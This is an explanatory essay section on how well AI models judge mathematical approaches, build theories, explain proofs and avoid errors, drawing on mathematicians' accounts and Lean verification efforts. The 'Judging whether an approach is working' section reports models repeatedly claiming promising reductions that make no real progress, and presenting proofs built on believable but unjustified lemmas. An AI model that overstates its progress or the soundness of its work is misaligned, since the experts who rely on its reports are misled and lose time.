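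Controlled tests such as First Proof measure how well models solve problems that someone else has chosen. There seems to be no comparable test of how well models and mathematicians choose directions, build theories or simplify proofs. Evidence about those activities comes mostly from individual experts, whose work and standards differ.

### Judging whether an approach is working

In August 2026 Gowers complained that ChatGPT 5.6 Pro kept claiming to have reduced his question to a much narrower one, without getting any closer to an answer. This is easy to do by accident. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. You can "reduce" it to the claim that every whole number n from 2 upwards is either prime or has primes at equal distances on either side of it. This sounds narrower, but it is the same conjecture, because two numbers add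 up to 2n exactly when they are equally far from n.

People make this mistake too. In November 2026, Alessandro Masullo announced a 940-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found without AI. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found that the whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis.

A model's report of a promising reduction is useful to an expert only if the model makes such reports more often when its approach is working. Suppose one in ten of a model's approaches is on the right track, and the model reports a promising reduction in 95% of those and 90% of the rest. A report should then raise the expert's confidence in the approach only from 10% to about 10.5%. If the model made such reports in 20% of its failing attempts, the expert's confidence should rise to about 35%.

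Pixton lost several days to a similar problem in 2026. He asked a model to prove a statement using an approach he suggested, and it produced a proof with four main steps. The first contained a small, useful observation that he had missed. Each of the other three depended on a very believable lemma with a sketchy or incorrect justification. He tried to understand the lemmas and get the model to fix them, then gave up and found a better argument to replace all three. In hindsight, he thought he should have kept the observation and ignored the rest.

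Models can also give up on an approach that is nearly right. In *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, Vatter describes giving ChatGPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model from 2025, a proof that he assigns to first-year students. The model appeared to write a flawed argument, spot the flaw, fail to repair it and then succeed with a different approach. The first argument needed only a small correction. Vatter would expect a person to sense that they were close and to abandon the approach only if they thought it couldn't work.

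Models also often seem to solve the same problems. Litt (2026) notes in *The End of Mathematics* that three groups found very similar proofs of a conjecture by Uriel Feige almost simultaneously, and that at least two of them had used AI. OpenAI also reproduced the Jacobian counterexample with an internal model after Alpöge had posted it, and Anthropic reproduced many of OpenAI's results. This is partly because people give models the same famous problems, and because knowing that a problem can be solved helps in solving it. But if models also tend to favour the same approaches, many models may try a narrower range of ideas than the same number of mathematicians with different tastes.

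This is the reported weakness most relevant to reasoning from first principles, because a solver with no ready-made method has to decide which of many unproven ideas is worth pursuing. It is unclear how much newer models have improved. Gowers was describing a model that OpenAI has since replaced, and in the Riemann proof Claude took over much of the work after Alpöge chose the direction.

### Asking questions and building theories

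Mathematicians build a theory by choosing definitions and finding a framework in which many results become natural. This work can be harder than the proofs that follow, as it was for one of Bessis's best theorems.

In September, Litt (2026) wrote in *A beginning for mathematics* that models were "arguably" worse than people at building theories, asking questions and explaining. A summary of an interview with him that month adds intuition and big-picture understanding (Li and Litt, 2026). *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* describes the advances it discusses as generally either counterexamples or new applications of known techniques. Litt noticed that some of the models' results had a "last mile" quality, because the model finished a problem on which other people had recently done deep work.

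The way developers train models may help explain this. Tao argues that solving problems suits machine learning because mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a correct proof, and a computer can check one. Mathematicians often disagree about which questions are interesting. Developers can therefore reward a model for a proof much more easily than for a good definition, whose value may take years to become clear.

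If this is the main reason, we would expect models to improve more slowly at building theories than at proving theorems. But training doesn't always need a perfect check. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown, who said in July 2025 that the company had developed techniques to make models much better at tasks whose results are hard to verify. He was talking about olympiad proofs written in ordinary language, which experts can take hours to mark. Judging a new theory is harder still, but developers could try something similar by training models on experts' opinions of definitions.

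Experts disagree about how far models have come. Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote in September that the systems he had worked with were "already producing beautiful new ideas" and doing far more than routine arguments (Sahai, 2026). Goldberg accepts that models have solved major problems, but doesn't think they can supply the key ideas that mathematics will need next, and doubts that they ever will. The UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences is closer to her view. It expects people to remain essential for choosing promising questions and providing key ideas, according to a report quoted in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026).

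These opinions are hard to test against the results so far, because companies have mostly given models problems with a definite answer rather than asking them to build theories. Pixton's attempts are more direct evidence, since he has asked models for things like a "nice description" of a mathematical object, but they are one person's experience in one part of mathematics.

The Riemann proof could show more clearly where models fall short of experts. McBurnett reports that Alpöge concludes from it that mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and that any real difficulty is a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment". On this view, a better theory would make the proof much shorter and more natural. If a model found such a theory without being told what to look for, that would be strong evidence that it can build theories, but nobody has reported such a case.

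Litt thinks it would be unwise for mathematicians to rely on this gap. In a talk in August, he imagined models starting to build theories and make conjectures around 2029, a future he wanted to avoid and said he was not predicting. But a month later he argued that universities adapt so slowly that models could overtake people at these skills before departments learned to reward them.

### Explaining and simplifying

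In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao distinguishes a theorem's first proof from its "right proof". After somebody proves a theorem, other mathematicians gradually restate it in its natural generality, connect it to related results and find a better argument. Tao considers this the most valuable stage of solving a problem, and the one AI is least able to speed up.

Two proofs of the same result can differ in how much they explain. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n². You can prove this by induction, but that proof doesn't show where n² comes from. If you instead write each odd number as a difference between consecutive squares, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 becomes (1 − 0) + (4 − 1) + (9 − 4) + (16 − 9), and everything cancels except 16. This second proof explains the result, and the same argument shows that 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 = 64, because those numbers are the differences between consecutive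 cubes.

Tao called AI's record on explaining proofs "decidedly mixed". The spelling and grammar were almost perfect, but models often spent a long time on trivial details and rushed through the most interesting parts. Pixton similarly complained that month that models either buried important details among unimportant ones or shortened an argument until it was wrong or meaningless. He considers their summaries of papers dangerous, because a reader can miss a condition that the main theorem needs.

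Even if models wrote proofs that were more pleasant to read, the proofs might still be hard to learn from. Tao points out that when people write proofs, they usually leave traces of the parts they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. Readers can use these to see where to slow down. A very polished proof can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

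A Lean proof can spell out so many small steps that the reader misses the overall argument. Goldberg compares it to walking directions that tell you to lift your left foot and move it six inches forward, which would get you to your destination without teaching you the route. She also notes that even a short solution may teach people little. Anyone can check the Jacobian counterexample, but she doesn't think it explains much.

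The Riemann proof was an extreme case. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) describes the unpublished written version as "slop" that Alpöge thought inappropriate to give to mathematicians. In late November, Kevin Buzzard, an expert on formal proof at Imperial College London, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

But models were soon helping to fix this. Besides the shorter Lean version and Rubinstein's guide, McBurnett lists a 73-page account that Claude drafted under the direction of the mathematician Jimmie Adriazola. The account identifies the steps it still accepts without verification. Within ten days of the announcement, the company Axiom had extended the method to a related hypothesis for whole families of number systems, assuming three published theorems. This is a step towards stating the result in its natural generality.

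These efforts show that models can do much of the work of simplifying a proof when people direct them, but not that models can find the right proof by themselves. Experts have had little time to judge how good the new explanations are.

A model's ability to simplify proofs is more relevant than its writing to whether it can reason from first principles. Replacing a long proof with a better one requires working out which parts matter, and that takes some of the same judgement as finding a proof. Poor writing alone isn't evidence that a model can't reason this way, since people can also find a good argument and explain it badly.

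### False proofs and easy mistakes

Models can fail at easy mathematics. Vatter's first-year problem is to show that if you choose n + 1 different whole numbers from 1 to 2n + 1, two of them have no common divisor except 1. For n = 2, this means choosing three numbers from 1 to 5.

Two consecutive numbers never share a divisor greater than 1. ChatGPT-5 Instant, which answers without extended reasoning, therefore sorted the numbers into the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on, leaving 2n + 1 by itself. If you choose both numbers from a pair, the proof is finished. But there are n + 1 groups, so you could choose one number from each. The model usually either overlooked the last group or claimed that an odd number never shares a divisor with an even one, which is false because 9 and 6 are both divisible by 3. In dozens of attempts, Vatter never saw it finish the proof correctly.

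Vatter's own solution uses the groups {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and so on. Anyone who takes one number from each group has to take 1, which shares no divisor greater than 1 with any other number.

The same model worked out that half of all primes have the form x² + 3y², such as 7 = 2² + 3 × 1². The proof uses algebraic number theory that people normally take years to learn. The model did well where it could use powerful known theorems but failed where it only had to check a claim against a definition, as we would expect from a system that relies on memorised methods. Vatter can't imagine a person who had learned enough to solve the primes problem making the model's mistake on the earlier one.

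Longer working greatly reduces errors of this kind. ChatGPT-5 Thinking solved Vatter's first problem, though clumsily. Willison asked Qwen3.8, an open model with 27 billion parameters, to add numbers of up to 13 digits and give the answers in words. Without reasoning, it got 1,195 of 5,070 sums right, or about 24%. With reasoning, it got 167 of 169 right, or about 99%. These are routine calculations, so the results show that a model can apply a known method more reliably when it writes out its steps, but not that it can manage without a known method.

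Research proofs need far greater reliability because they have so many steps. If a proof has 100 steps and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the whole proof has only a 37% chance. Raising each step's chance to 99.9% raises the proof's chance to 90%.

Mistakes in models' proofs can also be hard to find. Pixton wrote in 2025 that a human proof usually has only a few places where an error is likely, but that any line of a model's proof might be wrong. He had recently seen a model split a problem into cases for odd and even n, then assume in the even case that n/2 was odd, which fails for n = 4. By 2026 he often didn't try to verify a long proof from a model, because the question wasn't important enough to justify the effort.

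Some mathematicians use models to check other models' arguments. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, writes that models "still need considerable supervision". When one gives him a promising argument, he asks two or three others to find mistakes, then reads it critically himself. Their objections save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as proof, since models' errors are not independent. If three critics each missed a certain mistake 20% of the time, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time if their errors were independent, but could miss it almost 20% of the time if they shared a blind spot.

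Lean is a much stronger check, and models became far better at using it during 2026. Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean versions of 26 textbooks that Meta released in May turned out to be full of errors. In early September, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and experts judged the result sound. By 9 November, Anthropic could do the same work in 30 hours.

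More than half of the results in OpenAI's October release came without a complete Lean proof. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI soon removed three papers because of a sign error. Nobody knows how many mistakes remain in the other papers.

Human proofs also contain errors. When Axiom translated the classification of finite simple groups into Lean, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Another project found that 293 statements in Masullo's proof were false as printed.

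Models have therefore improved faster in reliability than in any of their other weak areas, at least where they can use Lean. But much of the improvement comes from better checking. A model that proposes ten false lemmas and one true one can still produce a flawless proof if Lean rejects the false ones, so readers can't tell from the finished proof how good the model's first guesses were.
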